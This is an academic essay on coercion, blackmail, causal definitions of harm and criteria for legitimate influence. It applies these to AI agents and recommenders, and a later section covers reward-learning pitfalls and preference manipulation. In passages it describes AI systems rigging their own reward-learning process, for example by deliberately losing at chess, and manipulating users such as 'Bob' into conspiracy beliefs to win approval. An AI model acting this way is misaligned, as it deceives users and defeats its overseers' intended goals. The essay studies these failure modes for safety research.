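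Michael Gorr asked why the recipient's preference should matter only when the two baselines differ. But if it always mattered, almost any condition could become a threat. For example, workers would prefer to be paid without working, so an employer who proposed to fire people for not working would be threatening them.

Frankfurt instead compares the proposal with what would happen without the proposer's contribution, because a merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than before but has merely made them a poorer offer. A companion handout, also titled *Coercion* (2026), calls this a "subtraction baseline". David Zimmerman similarly asks what the recipient's situation would be if the proposer were not actively keeping them from something better. He imagines a destitute person on an island who accepts work for very low pay. If the employer has prevented anyone from building boats,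 Zimmerman compares the wage with what the worker could have had on the mainland and calls the proposal coercive.

The subtraction baseline has the advantage of requiring no moral judgement, but it gives odd results when people depend on something the proposer owes them. Suppose S has a duty to maintain a dyke that keeps plot A dry, and says it will stop unless T takes plot B. Without S, plot A would flood and be worth 1. Refusing S would also leave T with 1, so on the subtraction baseline S has made an offer. But T expects 3 from plot A and is entitled to it, so on both of Nozick's baselines S has made a threat.

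### Rights, alternatives and power

In *Coercion* (1987), Alan Wertheimer uses the moral baseline and adds a second test. S makes a threat if it proposes to leave T worse off than T ought to be, which usually means violating T's rights. The threat coerces T only if T also has no reasonable choice but to give in. Kiener illustrates the second test with two threats. Someone threatened with losing an arm may be entitled to give in by damaging a car, but someone threatened with losing their flowers is not entitled to give in by killing a person. In the two-plot case, burning the crops would violate T's rights, and T wrongs nobody by moving to plot B, so the threat probably passes both tests.

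The second test depends on what is at stake. A threat to break a window might be wrongful interference without excusing whatever the victim does to prevent it. Kiener reports that some theorists therefore reject a single concept of coercion and distinguish between coercion that wrongs the victim, coercion that reduces the victim's blame and coercion that invalidates the victim's consent.

Other accounts focus on T's alternatives. Allen Wood counts people as coerced when they act because they have no acceptable alternative. Serena Olsaretti uses a similar condition to define when a choice is not voluntary, and judges acceptability by an objective list of needs. In the two-plot case, suppose T needs at least 1.5 to live on. Under the threat, plot A yields only 1, so T has no acceptable alternative to plot B. But T is in the same position after a real flood, when S has only told the truth. The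 condition explains why T is forced to move in both cases, but it needs an addition to distinguish being forced by S from being forced by the flood.

Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, starts from the coercer's power. On his account, coercion is the use of an ability to stop other people from doing a wide range of things. He counts both force and threats as coercion. The clearest examples are killing, injuring and imprisoning people, and threatening to do so. Depriving someone of food, shelter or tools can have a similar effect. Recognising these cases does not require a baseline.

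This account has some unusual results. A small parking fine is coercive because the state can impose heavier and heavier penalties on anyone who refuses to pay, while a private club's much larger fine usually isn't, because a member can ignore it and leave. A law against murder is coercive even if everyone who obeys it would have done so without any penalty, since coercion on this account is something the powerful agent does and need not change any particular action.

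Applying Anderson's account to the two-plot case requires more information than the payoffs. If T lives on its harvest and has no way to protect it, S's threat is close to his central examples. If T has other income and burnt crops are only an expensive nuisance, S may not have enough power over T for the threat to count as coercion. The account therefore makes some distinctions that payoffs don't capture, but what counts as "a wide range of activities" is a matter of degree.

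### Commitment and credible threats

Once T has taken plot A, burning the crops would only leave S 0.5 worse off, so S's threat works only if something commits S to carrying it out. Anderson complains that philosophers usually take a threat's credibility for granted. He imagines that Smith threatens to smash Jones's car with a sledgehammer unless Jones pays $50. Jones might be able to lock the car in a garage, retaliate or call the police. Smith might also have no reason to smash the car once Jones has refused. If he would enjoy smashing it, the threat is more credible, but he also has a reason to smash the car after Jones has paid, so he needs a reason that applies only if Jones refuses.

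One such reason is reputation, which matters to states and mafias because they make threats repeatedly. Suppose S makes the same demand every year and T's successors give in only if S has never failed to carry out a threat. Let $p$ be the probability, each year, that there will be another year. Burning the crops costs S 0.5 now and preserves an expected future income of

$$2p+2p^2+2p^3+\dots=\frac{2p}{1-p}$$

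This is more than 0.5 whenever $p$ is greater than 0.2, so S does not have to be very patient. If the police would fine S 2.5 for the fire, burning would cost S 3 in total, and $p$ would have to be greater than 0.6.

The other reason is that carrying out the threat may achieve the same goal, though less efficiently. A robber would rather have the victim hand over the wallet, but can take it by force. Suppose S could drive T from plot A to plot B, but doing so would reduce S's payoff by 1. If S would still gain 1 overall by doing this after a refusal, its threat would need no separate commitment.

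A bluffer has neither reason but can benefit from other people's reputations. Anderson compares bluffers to free riders, because their threats work only if enough similar people have carried out theirs. In the two-plot case, if a fraction $q$ of such threats are real, plot A is worth $3-2q$ to T on average. T gives in if this is less than 2, so bluffs work when more than half of these threats are real. The lying S similarly depends on other speakers being honest.

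The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the more readily we excuse people who harm others under threat, the more reasonable it becomes to give in to such threats, and the more useful they become to the people making them.

### Open influence is not enough

The logic that Leturc and Bonnet use to define manipulation includes a definition of coercion. In words, they describe coercion as influence by pressure without concealment. Leaving out any further aims S may have, their formula is

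$$E^d_S\big(E^d_T\varphi \,\wedge\, K_T E^d_S E^d_T\varphi\big)$$

This means that S deliberately gets T to deliberately bring about $\varphi$, and deliberately makes sure T knows S is doing so. A robber with a gun fits the formula because the robber wants the victim to know who is applying the pressure.

But the formula contains nothing that represents the pressure. Suppose an employer openly offers a worker a better job so that the worker will take it, and the worker accepts. The employer has deliberately got the worker to accept deliberately, and has made sure the worker knows this, so the formula classifies an ordinary job offer as coercion. In the two-plot case, it covers the offer as well as the threat. It also covers honest advice, if S tells T about a real flood and makes clear that it wants T to move.

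The formula is also too narrow, because it requires T to know that S is behind the influence. If S sends an anonymous letter threatening to burn T's crops, T knows about the threat but not who made it. The formula therefore classifies the letter as manipulation rather than coercion, because S has deliberately hidden its role. T must know about the penalty to be coerced, but need not be able to identify S.

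### Two causal definitions of harm

To represent the penalty, we need a definition of making someone worse off. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, add two things to a causal model: a utility for each outcome and a default utility $d$. An action $x$ that leads to outcome $o$ harms someone if

1. $u(o)<d$, so that the outcome is worse for the person than the default, and
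2. for some alternative action $x'$ and some outcome $o'$ with $u(o)<u(o')$, doing $x$ rather than $x'$ caused $o$ rather than $o'$.

"Caused" here means actual causation, as in the case of Suzy's and Billy's rocks. So if Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball would have killed him, the heart attack harmed him, even though he would have been no better off without it.

The default utility separates harming someone from failing to benefit them. Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the second condition holds. But if the default is that Robin has no clubs, he is no worse off than the default, so the first condition fails and Batman has not harmed him.

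Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use a default action instead. For an action $a$ in context $x$ with outcome $y$, the harm is

$$h(a,x,y)=\sum_{y^*}\Pr(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}$$

Here $\bar a$ is the default action and $y^*$ is an outcome it might have produced. The formula measures how much better off the person would have been under the default action, counting only the possibilities in which they would have been better off. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped.

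Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, but half of the patients killed by the second treatment would have survived without it. If a recovery is worth 1 and no treatment is the default, the expected harm is 0 for the first treatment and 0.1 for the second. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the gain in expected utility over the default action. Here the gain is 0.3 for both treatments (0.3 − 0 for the first and 0.4 − 0.1 for the second).

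Beckers and colleagues object that, on this definition, the default action can never cause harm. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug, and a rare allergic reaction leaves the patient far worse off than the illness would have. If following the guidelines is the default, the definition implies that the doctor did no harm. A default utility avoids this result because it need not be the utility of any particular action.

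Neither definition identifies coercion if we apply it to what T ends up with. The threat leaves T worse off by 1, but so do the lie and the bypass. If plot A had a bad enough hidden defect, the threat would leave T better off and would still be coercion.

The solution is to apply the definition of harm to what S has said it will do if T refuses. Suppose T takes plot A and S responds as it said it would. If the default utility is 3, burning the crops harms T, because it leaves T with 1 instead of 3. Withholding a payment leaves T with 3 instead of the 4.5 it would have had if S had paid anyway. Since 3 is not below the default, S has only failed to benefit T, as Batman failed to benefit Robin.

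### A definition of coercion in a causal game

Leturc and Bonnet's formula contains a demand but no penalty, and the definitions of harm contain a penalty but no demand. The following definition, which is original to this report, combines the two in a structural causal game. Let $a$ be the action S wants from T, and $a'$ the alternative S wants T to give up. Let $c$ be S's commitment, a rule that fixes what S will do after each choice T might make. $U_T(a',c)$ is T's payoff from $a'$ under that commitment, and $b(a')$ is its payoff from $a'$ in the baseline situation. S coerces T into doing $a$ if

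1. S commits to $c$ before T chooses, and T knows about the commitment
2. $U_T(a',c)<b(a')$, so that S's penalty puts the alternative below the baseline
3. T does $a$, but would have done $a'$ if S had left the payoff from $a'$ at the baseline and kept the rest of the commitment
4. S intends T to do $a$, in the causal sense, and makes the commitment for that reason.

With a baseline of 3 for plot A, the threat meets every condition. It reduces the payoff from plot A to 1, and without the penalty T would compare 3 with 2 and stay on plot A. S also intends T to take plot B, as in all five versions. The offer fails the second condition because plot A still yields 3, and the truth, the lie and the bypass fail it because they contain no penalty.

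The third condition requires the penalty to change T's choice. Under the mixed proposal, in which S pays 1.5 for plot B and burns the crops on plot A, T would have taken plot B for the payment alone, so S has threatened T but not coerced it. If the payment were only 0.5, plot B would be worth 2.5 to T, less than an unburnt plot A. The penalty would then change T's choice, and S would have coerced T.

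The definition excludes bluffs, because a penalty that S cannot impose does not change T's real payoffs. Most accounts of coercion include successful bluffs. One can include them by using the payoffs in the game T believes it is playing and requiring only that T believe S is committed. A successful bluff then counts as both deception and coercion, which seems right.

### The habitual burner

Now suppose that every year S burns the crops on whichever plot T picks. Plot A then yields 1 and plot B yields 0, so T normally takes plot A. This year S proposes to spare plot B. T takes plot B and gets 2.

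Compared with the 1 that T expected, this is a gain. Compared with the 3 that T would have had if nobody had burnt anything, it is a loss. The definition of coercion gives opposite results for the two baselines:

| | Offer | Threat | Habitual burner, expected baseline | Habitual burner, moral baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T's payoff from A under S's commitment | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| T's payoff from B under S's commitment | 3.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
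| Baseline payoff from A | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| T's choice if A were at the baseline | B | A | B | A |
| Coercion? | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The last two columns have the same causal graph and the same payoffs under S's commitment, and differ only in the baseline. In the model, T would get 1 if S made no proposal and 3 if S burnt nothing, but neither the graph nor its functions determine which of these is the right baseline.

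Both definitions of harm leave the choice of default open. If S's default action is burning, then burning plot A after a refusal causes no harm, but if the default is leaving the crops alone, it causes a harm of 2. Likewise, the fire is harmless if the default utility is 1 and harmful if it is 3. Beckers and colleagues illustrate this with tipping. If Batman doesn't tip a waiter, the causal structure is the same as when he keeps the golf clubs, and the utilities can be too. Yet he plausibly harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not one in a country where nobody expects a tip. Beckers and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default and regard this flexibility as an advantage, because it shows exactly what people disagree about.

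The moral baseline seems clearly better in the habitual burner's case. Under the expected baseline, S could turn its future threats into offers by burning T's crops often enough. But the reason to reject that result is that S had no right to burn the crops, which is not a fact about the causal structure.

### Threats and warnings

An employer tells workers that the factory will close if they vote for a union. This is a threat if the employer would rather keep the factory open and has committed to closing it to influence the vote. If the employer would close it anyway because the factory would lose money, and says so only to inform the workers, the statement is a warning. *Coercion* explains that, on Nozick's view, S makes a threat only if part of S's reason for bringing about the consequence is that it makes T's alternative worse.

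The fourth condition of the causal definition is meant to distinguish threats from warnings, but some cases are difficult to classify. Suppose an employer would close the factory to avoid losses if the union wins, but announces this plan to discourage workers from voting for the union. The announcement is a warning if the condition applies to the plan to close the factory, but it may be a threat if the condition applies to the act of announcing it.

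Whether S would still want to carry out the penalty after a refusal only partly distinguishes threats from warnings. S would not want to burn T's crops, since doing so would lower its utility by 0.5, and this reluctance is good evidence of a threat. Willingness to carry out the penalty is not good evidence of a warning, because the employer would want to close the factory after a refusal, but the robber would also want to use force, and the robber is certainly not just giving a warning.

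### Exploitative offers

Joel Feinberg describes a millionaire who will pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the child's mother has sex with him. Feinberg calls the offer coercive because the mother's only alternative to accepting it is unacceptable. The millionaire did not cause the illness, and without him the child would die. Refusing therefore leaves the mother no worse off than she would be on the expected or subtraction baseline, so under the causal definition, his proposal is not coercive on either one. It would be coercive on the moral baseline if he had a duty to pay for the treatment.

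This does not make the offer acceptable. Even if the millionaire does not threaten the mother, he may still exploit her situation, and on Olsaretti's account her acceptance is not voluntary because she has no acceptable alternative. Calling all such offers coercive would make it harder to distinguish people who take advantage of a desperate situation from people who create one.

In Zimmerman's example, an island employer blocks every boat and offers a worker a job. Suppose the worker would get 0 by refusing the job, 0.5 by taking it and 3 by leaving the island. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the disagreement about such offers may be mostly verbal, since any coercion lies in blocking the boats and not in the offer of work. Under the causal definition, the classification depends on what the commitment of S, the employer, includes. If it includes blocking the boats, S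 has reduced the worker's alternative to the job from 3 to 0. If the modeller treats the lack of boats as a background fact, the alternative was already 0, and the offer raises the worker's payoff to 0.5.

Some philosophers think the cause of the worker's position matters less than the employer's power. Joan McGregor argues that a stronger party coerces a weaker one if it takes advantage of the weaker party's dependence on it and of its own ability to influence whether some serious evil befalls the weaker party. Her account could apply even if a storm had destroyed the boats. A payoff table for a single proposal would not show this dependence, because it leaves out the other people the worker might have dealt with.

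### Blackmail with true information

Suppose S knows that T once stole seed from its neighbours, and threatens to tell them if T takes plot A. The neighbours would then stop trading with T, which would reduce its payoff by 2. T would get 1 from plot A and 2 from plot B, the same as under the threat to burn the crops. S has not deceived T or anybody else.

If T could have expected S to keep quiet, S's penalty puts plot A below the expected baseline, and the causal definition counts this as coercion. On the moral baseline, the result depends on whether T has a right to S's silence. T may have no such right, since telling the neighbours would be lawful and might even be good. A rights-based account then seems to imply that S has not coerced T, although blackmail is a familiar example of coercion.

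According to Kiener, some defenders of moralised accounts reply that a proposal can be illegitimate because it connects two things that should be separate, even if the act it threatens is legitimate. For example, whether S reports the theft should have nothing to do with which plot T farms. Stephen White's related explanation is that conditional threats make the target responsible for preventing something that should not be their responsibility. This also covers emotional blackmail in which someone threatens to harm themselves.

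These replies are more promising than the simpler principle that threatening an act is wrong exactly when carrying it out would be wrong. Blackmail is one counterexample. Nuclear deterrence may be another, since some people think a country may threaten retaliation that would be wrong to carry out. However, the replies require a judgement about which things it is legitimate to connect, which a causal model does not supply either.

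Anderson distinguishes between kinds of blackmail. A blackmailer who threatens to reveal a person's homosexuality or ancestry in a hostile society uses that society's power against someone who has done nothing wrong. A person who has hidden their own misconduct has given the blackmailer power over them, and Anderson thinks this kind of blackmail is less concerning. This explains why T's theft affects our sympathy, but S still uses the secret to control a choice unrelated to the theft.

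### Lawful penalties

In the earlier example, the regulator has committed itself to fining S 3 for lying about plot A. S knows this and gives up lying because of it. The regulator has coerced S if the baseline is what S could expect before the fine existed, but not if the baseline is what S is entitled to, because S has no right to keep the profits of lying.

Edmundson (2010) uses this kind of reasoning to question whether law is coercive. If the state may justly punish a crime, then by threatening punishment it does not threaten to leave criminals worse off than they ought to be. Many people find this hard to accept, because the state's power to punish is one of the standard examples of coercion. A police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" also seems to coerce the person with the gun, even if the officer is justified.

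One response is that a penalty can be wrong, other things being equal, and still be justified overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Wertheimer among those who accept justified coercion on these grounds. Anderson instead leaves moral judgement out of the definition of coercion, and counts both lawful punishment and armed self-defence as possible examples. On his view, we have reason to keep track of coercive power even when someone uses it well, because the same power could also be used for bad purposes.

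The causal definition can follow either approach, depending on the baseline. It differs from Anderson's account when the law changes nobody's behaviour. If S would never have lied, the fine makes no difference to its choice, so the third condition fails. Under the causal definition, the regulator has therefore not coerced S, although it has the power to do so and has announced that it will use it.

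## What makes influence legitimate

Legitimate influence may have a defining feature of its own, rather than being whatever remains once we exclude deception, manipulation and coercion. Few people would object to the regulator's fine that deters S from lying, even if it coerces S, but most would object to the millionaire's proposal to the sick child's mother, even if it does not coerce her. If legitimate influence were defined only by exclusion, honest advice, fair offers and good teaching would have nothing in common except what they lack, and exploitation would have to be added to the list. A defining feature would also be useful to engineers, because it is easier to train an agent to meet one condition than to foresee every kind of trick.

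Whether influence benefits its target does not determine whether it is legitimate. A lie that happens to save T from a defective plot is still a lie. Honest competition can also leave T exactly as badly off as the threat to burn its crops did. Suppose that plot A grows barley and S starts selling better barley at a lower price. Plot A is then worth only 1 to T, so T moves to plot B and gets 2. Four other criteria are more promising, and each has a formal version.

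### Having no incentive to influence

Designers often can't say what effect they want a system to have on people. For example, they are unlikely to agree on which political opinions a news recommender should encourage, but they may agree that it should not try to change anyone's opinions. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. Another of their examples is the market price of an asset, which the law may forbid an agent to influence deliberately.

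Their solution is a path-specific objective, which ignores whatever an agent gains through the delicate part. It works as follows:

1. Separate the delicate part of the world, $Z$, from the rest.
2. Choose a default action $\bar a$, such as doing nothing, and work out how $Z$ would develop after it.
3. For each action $a$ the agent could take, work out its utility if $Z$ developed as it would after $\bar a$ while everything else responded to $a$.
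4. Train the agent to choose the action with the highest utility on this calculation.

The quantity in step 3 is $\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}$, where $\pi$ is the policy the agent will follow later. In this calculation, $Z$ does not depend on $a$, so no path runs from the agent's action through $Z$ to its utility. By the path test, the agent has no instrumental control incentive on $Z$.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The agent earns a reward of 1 by going the long way and 10 by going the short way, but someone is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them and earns 10. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the calculation assumes they are still on the path even after a push, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the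 person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way.

In the two-plot case, the effect of the method depends on which part of T we treat as delicate. The table gives S's utility on the new calculation, with "do nothing" as the default:

| S's move | T's choice is delicate | T's belief about the flood is delicate | T's way of choosing is delicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
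| Truth | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Lie | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Offer | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Threat | −0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Bypass | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Treating T's choice as delicate amounts to cutting the path to it, which again removes S's reason for every move. If only T's belief is delicate, S has no reason to report a flood but still gains 2 by threatening T or triggering the quirk. If only T's way of choosing is delicate, S has no reason to trigger the quirk but can still gain by lying or threatening. We could remove the threat by also treating the plots' value to T as delicate, but this would remove the offer too. Whichever states we treat as delicate, we cannot keep the truth and the offer while removing the other three moves, because the truth and the lie work through the same variable, as do the offer and the threat.

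If T's belief is delicate, even a selfless adviser would stop giving advice. Suppose S cares only about T's harvest and knows that plot A has flooded. The calculation assumes that T stays ignorant whatever S says, so a warning seems worth no more than silence, and S will not speak if speaking takes any effort.

The method also doesn't prevent accidental influence. Farquhar and colleagues say the method makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at that state are unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but not when someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet.

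Their own simulation of a recommender lacks this stability, because its users become more interested in whatever they see. Treating the users' preferences as delicate slowed their drift without stopping it, and the recommendations remained about as accurate. Even random recommendations caused some drift. In a worse case, the posts that interest a user most might also be the ones that radicalise them. A recommender with no incentive to radicalise anyone would still show those posts.

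Lacking an incentive is therefore not enough to make influence legitimate. It isn't necessary either, since the honest S and the baker have incentives too.

### Having no control over what is learned

Some agents must learn what people want while already acting on it. Such an agent may influence what it learns, perhaps by talking people into wanting something easy to provide. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties meant to prevent this.

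A learning process, $\rho$, gives the probability of each possible reward function $R$ after a complete history $h$ of actions and observations. The agent has a prior $\xi$ over the environments $\mu$ it might be in. The process is unriggable if the agent's policy $\pi$ makes no difference to the reward function it should expect to end up with. In symbols, this average must be the same for every $\pi$:

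$$\sum_h P(h\mid \pi,\xi)\sum_R P(R\mid h,\rho)\,R$$

(The full definition also requires this from every point partway through a history.) The process is uninfluenceable if the environment alone determines how likely each reward function is to be the right one, so that the agent can only discover it. Formally, there must be some distribution $\eta$ over reward functions, given the environment, for which

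$$P(R\mid h,\rho)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid \eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h,\xi)$$

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse is not true. Armstrong and colleagues show this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. The properties of this process depend on what the parents would say:

| What the parents would say | What the choice of parent affects | Unriggable? | Uninfluenceable? |
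|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Each is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | The answer whenever they disagree, but not the odds | Yes | No |
| The mother would say banker and the father doctor | The answer | No | No |

In the last case, the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. In the middle case, the two careers are equally likely whichever parent the child asks. But if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", then banking is certain to be the right career if the child asks her, and medicine if the child asks him. No fact about the environment could make both certain, so the process is influenceable.

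An agent can exploit a process of this middle kind. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded if that side loses instead. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make this change, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

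Riggable processes can be worse. In one version of the career example, banking is worth 10 and medicine is worth 1, and the agent knows that both parents would say "doctor". Until it asks, however, the process assigns equal probability to each career being the right one. So the agent avoids asking and goes straight into banking. By its own calculation it expects 4.9 after a small penalty for travel, but by the standard its parents would have given it, it gets −0.1.

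Armstrong and colleagues' solution is to use an answer the agent can't affect. If an agent is told to pursue whatever goal someone puts in an envelope an hour from now, it can forge the note. If it is instead told to pursue the goal that someone *would* have written had the agent never been switched on, it gains nothing by forging a note.

This protects T's goals from S, but also prevents S from learning from a legitimate change of mind. Suppose T would have written "prepare plot A for me", and S then truthfully tells T that plot A has flooded. T now wants plot B, but S must go on preparing plot A. The problem disappears if the envelope contains T's deeper goal, a good harvest, but people can have good reasons to change their deeper goals too. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid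 this, designers would have to settle a great deal in advance.

The property also does not restrict how S pursues the goal it has learned. If S knows from the envelope that T wants a good harvest, and plot A has a hidden defect, S can trigger the quirk to move T to plot B. This bypasses T's judgement, even though S has not influenced what it was learning.

### Staying close to what would have happened anyway

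Another approach allows some influence but limits how far it moves people from where they would otherwise have been. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) let a person's way of evaluating outcomes, $\theta$, change over time. They define the "natural" evolution of $\theta$ as how it would develop if the system did nothing, and say that a system influences the person if its actions change the probabilities of how $\theta$ develops compared with this natural evolution.

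For recommenders, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) approximates this baseline by estimating how users' preferences would change if they saw random recommendations. Large departures from it are a reason to investigate a system further. According to the paper, any list of safe changes is likely to be incomplete, so this method will also penalise some harmless systems.

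Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, turn the idea into a limit. They argue that AI systems inevitably shape what people want, so designers should govern this influence instead of trying to eliminate it. One of their constraints compares a policy $\pi$ with a baseline policy $\pi_0$. The gap between them at time $t$ is

$$\Delta_t=d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

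where $d$ is some measure of distance between average preferences. The gap must never exceed a maximum $\delta_{\max}$, and the sum of the gaps over time must not exceed a budget $B$.

Suppose a user's taste for angry posts would have stayed at 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a recommender raises it by 0.1 a week for four weeks. The weekly gaps between the user's actual taste and 0.2 are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which add up to 1. If the budget is 0.8, the recommender fails because the total is over budget. If it had stopped influencing the user after the second week, the gap would have stayed at 0.2 and the four-week total would have been 0.7. But a lasting change adds to the total every week, so even this smaller change would eventually push the total over the budget.

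Kanwal and Tran intend the other limit, $\delta_{\max}$, to restrict how fast preferences change, but it restricts only how far they are from the baseline, so a sudden jump to 0.4 and a slow drift to 0.4 count the same. The formula also compares averages, so a system equally likely to push a user to either political extreme could leave the average in the middle and appear to have no influence. Comparing whole distributions, as Carroll and colleagues do, would avoid this.

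A deeper problem is that the baseline itself may be bad. Kanwal and Tran admit that a baseline of no intervention works for limiting manipulation but is inadequate where people's existing preferences encode structural harm, such as discrimination, addiction or violence. If a gambler's habit would get worse without intervention, a system that helped the gambler quit would move them further from the baseline than one that did nothing. Kanwal and Tran allow other baselines, such as what a human tutor would do in education, but someone still has to choose the baseline, just as someone has to choose one for judging threats.

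Keeping people's preferences close to how they would naturally evolve is also different from judging results by the preferences they would naturally have had. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit about a man named Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he does nothing about it and would hate the life if he had it. A system that served his natural preferences would push him into poetry, which would change those preferences and make him miserable. If designers instead forbid any departure from the natural evolution of preferences, the system's best option in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples is to do nothing.

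The two-plot case shows that the baseline also misses much of what makes influence legitimate. S's lie and threat do not change T's preferences, so a limit on preference change allows both. Comparing T's choices instead would not distinguish the lie from the truth, because both move T from plot A to plot B.

### The target's endorsement

Perhaps the target of the influence should judge whether it is legitimate. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudges, proposed that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, describes a version of this test in which people learn afterwards how the nudge worked. The nudge passes if they are happy both with their decision and with having been influenced in that way.

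This is the only candidate test that gives the right answer in all five versions of the two-plot case. Once T knows everything, it will be glad of the true report and the offer, but it will object to the lie, the threat and the bypass, each of which left it worse off by 1.

Endorsement also fits a prominent view of autonomy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) calls "coherentist". On this view, people govern themselves if their motives fit their own point of view, for example because they want to have the desires that move them. But on a strict version, it doesn't matter where that point of view came from. An addict who doesn't object to the addiction would count as autonomous, and so, it seems, would someone whose approval S has manufactured.

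In Pettigrew's example, a person is firmly against adopting a child, but the government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail until they agree to adopt. They come to love the child so much that when they learn what the government did, they are glad of it. The campaign passes the test only because it changed the values they use to judge it. L. A. Paul and Sunstein had raised this kind of problem themselves. In *As Judged by Themselves* (2025), they conclude that for some life-changing decisions the test has no unique answer, because people might be happy whichever way they chose.

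A system that maximised later approval would have a reason to exploit this. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer. He values being shown them at −100 at first and at +100 once he believes. If the system's score is the sum of Bob's opinions at each moment, three rounds give −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so it converts him. If only his final opinion counts, even one round is worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues think that training language models on human ratings may resemble scoring only the final opinion, because raters judge a response after it has affected them.

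Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found some evidence that approval can be misleading. They examined 1.5 million conversations with the AI model Claude for risks of distorting users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, which could distort a user's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But among rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of positive ratings than average. Some users who had sent personal messages drafted by Claude later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The study mostly measured the potential for harm, and people may sincerely want to defer to an AI system, but a good rating at the time is still weak evidence of lasting endorsement.

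Judging influence by a person's earlier preferences does not solve the problem. Pettigrew considers someone who, before logging on to social media, installs an app that will log them off after five minutes. Once online they will want to stay, but it seems reasonable to side with the earlier self. In the adoption case, however, siding with the earlier self would also rule out openly encouraging someone to become a parent if they don't yet want to be one. Kanwal and Tran instead use people's final preferences and limit how dissatisfied people may be when they look back. This is a reasonable safeguard against regret, but the government's adoption campaign would meet that limit.

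One could instead consult all of a person's possible selves. Carroll and colleagues call a policy $\pi$ unambiguously desirable if

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every }\theta$$

where $EU_\theta$ is expected utility by the standards of $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. This protects Bob, because his original self objects to the conspiracy theories. But it gives a veto to every self the system could bring about, including a fanatical one. Suppose a course of therapy would help Bob but could conceivably turn him into someone who despised therapy. That possible self could block it. In many settings, doing nothing is the only policy that passes.

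A compromise between the selves is less restrictive. In *Nudging for changing selves* (2023), Pettigrew seeks to replace Thaler and Sunstein's test, drawing on his view that people facing decisions that may change their values should use a weighted average of their past, present and future selves' utilities. Suppose a person now values childless life at 8 and adoption at 4, but would value adoption at 14 after becoming a parent. If they stayed childless, their values would not change, so that option scores 8 whatever the weights, leaving past selves aside. Adoption scores 9 if the present and future selves get equal weight, but only 7 if the present self gets a weight of 0.7. The result therefore depends on weights that nobody knows how to set. The average also covers only the outcome, so the test would need a further condition to exclude subliminal messages.

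Carroll and colleagues note that if we keep all the numbers in Bob's case but change the story, the same influence can seem desirable. For instance, the system might be introducing Bob to a kind of music that he hates at first and then loves. They suggest more generally that the formal structure of such a case may not determine which of the person's preferences should count.

### Consent and the ability to refuse

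One response is to look at how the influence worked as well as whether the target approves of it. Judging whether someone consented requires this anyway. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper about social robots, argues that however well informed people are, they have not consented if the decision was never really theirs. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) makes a similar point about AI systems that present pressure as care. Such a system can lead people to a decision through framing, warmth and gentle repetition without saying anything false, and they may not notice its influence. Their apparent consent is then poor evidence of autonomy, and disclosure alone will not fix the problem.

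Some theories of autonomy offer a suitable condition. According to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls responsiveness-to-reasoning accounts, people govern themselves if they can evaluate their motives in light of their other beliefs and desires, and change those motives accordingly. Indoctrination that removed this ability would put the indoctrinators in charge, even if their victims strongly approved. We could call influence legitimate if the target would endorse it with full information and was able to question and reject it while it was happening. The adoption campaign's subliminal messages fail the second requirement. A friend who openly argued for adoption would meet both requirements if the person later agreed.

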